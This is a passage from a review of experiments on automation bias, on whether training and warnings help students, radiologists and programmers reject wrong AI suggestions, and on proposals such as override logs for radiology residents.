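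It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. After five correct diagnoses, none of the students who had seen an early failure followed the wrong one, compared with six of those who hadn't. After 20, two of the students who had seen a failure followed it, compared with three of the others. Those who had seen a failure kept checking more of the relevant information throughout the longer session (97% compared with 92%), but the groups of 22 were too small to show whether this still protected them at the end.

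More checking also doesn't always help. Five of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Four of them seemed to have taken in little of that information. A programmer could similarly open every file that a false bug report mentions and still accept the report.

### Does one gain cost the other?

Training people to reject flags could make them dismiss true ones, and training them to search unflagged places could make them report more flaws that aren't there. The Warwick experiments showed little sign of the first problem, as participants given the strong warning didn't miss significantly more correctly boxed cancers. When cancers were rarer, the warned participants were more reluctant to report one, but they were better at telling films with a correctly boxed cancer from healthy films. In Skitka's experiment, students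 who followed fewer wrong instructions didn't miss more unannounced events.

The evidence on the second problem is thinner. Bahner and colleagues found no rise in wrong repairs among students who had learned to look for missed faults, but they didn't report how often students suspected a fault when there was none. The extra searching required a third more requests for information. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

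The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The experimental results are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Students given Skitka's best training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and false boxes still caused errors despite the strong Warwick warning. But the training and the warning both reduced the number of errors.

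### Tests with radiologists

Most participants in these training experiments were students. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, however, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tried to change radiologists' attitudes with short videos. The videos covered what medical AI can do, its pitfalls, or both, and some radiologists saw no video. The radiologists then rated 15 mammograms for signs of cancer. They could open an AI suggestion for each breast, and eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong.

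The videos made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Across the study, which also tested ways of explaining the suggestions, radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The study had 92 radiologists in seven groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The videos also covered medical AI in general, and a radiologist who learns that AI has pitfalls still doesn't know which suggestions to doubt.

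In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) used more specific lessons. They showed 20 radiologists three lung scans that illustrated what an AI program could find, what it missed and where it raised false alarms. Half also answered questions about the program and got feedback. Both versions improved the radiologists' understanding of the program.

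The radiologists then read seven scans, first alone and then with the AI's findings. They changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 readings, usually upwards. How often they changed their assessments didn't differ significantly between the two versions of the tutorial. Everyone had a tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether having one affected decisions. All seven scans came from patients with lung cancer, so the test is also a poor guide to needless follow-up in healthy people.

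Programming teachers have also begun to use deliberate errors. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom platform that puts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code so that students have to inspect, test and repair it. This gives them practice in finding flaws that nobody has flagged. The study examines how students respond to the bugs, how they repair them and what they think they learn, but not whether the practice later helps them reject a critic's false flags.

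### Proposals for residents and local audits

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists about AI's limits early and following their progress, because they are the most vulnerable to over-reliance. This fits the experiments in which inexperienced radiologists accepted the most false findings, but the paper doesn't test the training it proposes.

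Pesapane proposes nine skills for radiology residents, including forming a judgement before opening the AI's output, noticing when they have started to read faster, and watching for a decline in the AI's accuracy after installation. His team's experiment in Milan gives some reason to doubt that forming a judgement first helps much, since wrong advice misled radiologists almost as often when they saw it after making a judgement as when they saw it beforehand.

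He also suggests that residents write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, he argues, the record would show where the tool fails in their own department. Adding each patient's final diagnosis would let the department estimate the precision of the flags and see which kinds were usually false. But the log would leave out any cancer that both the AI and the resident had missed, because they would have agreed. To find those, the department would have to recheck the earlier films of women later diagnosed with cancer. Similarly, a software team would have to trace bugs found after release back to changes that both the AI and a human reviewer had passed.
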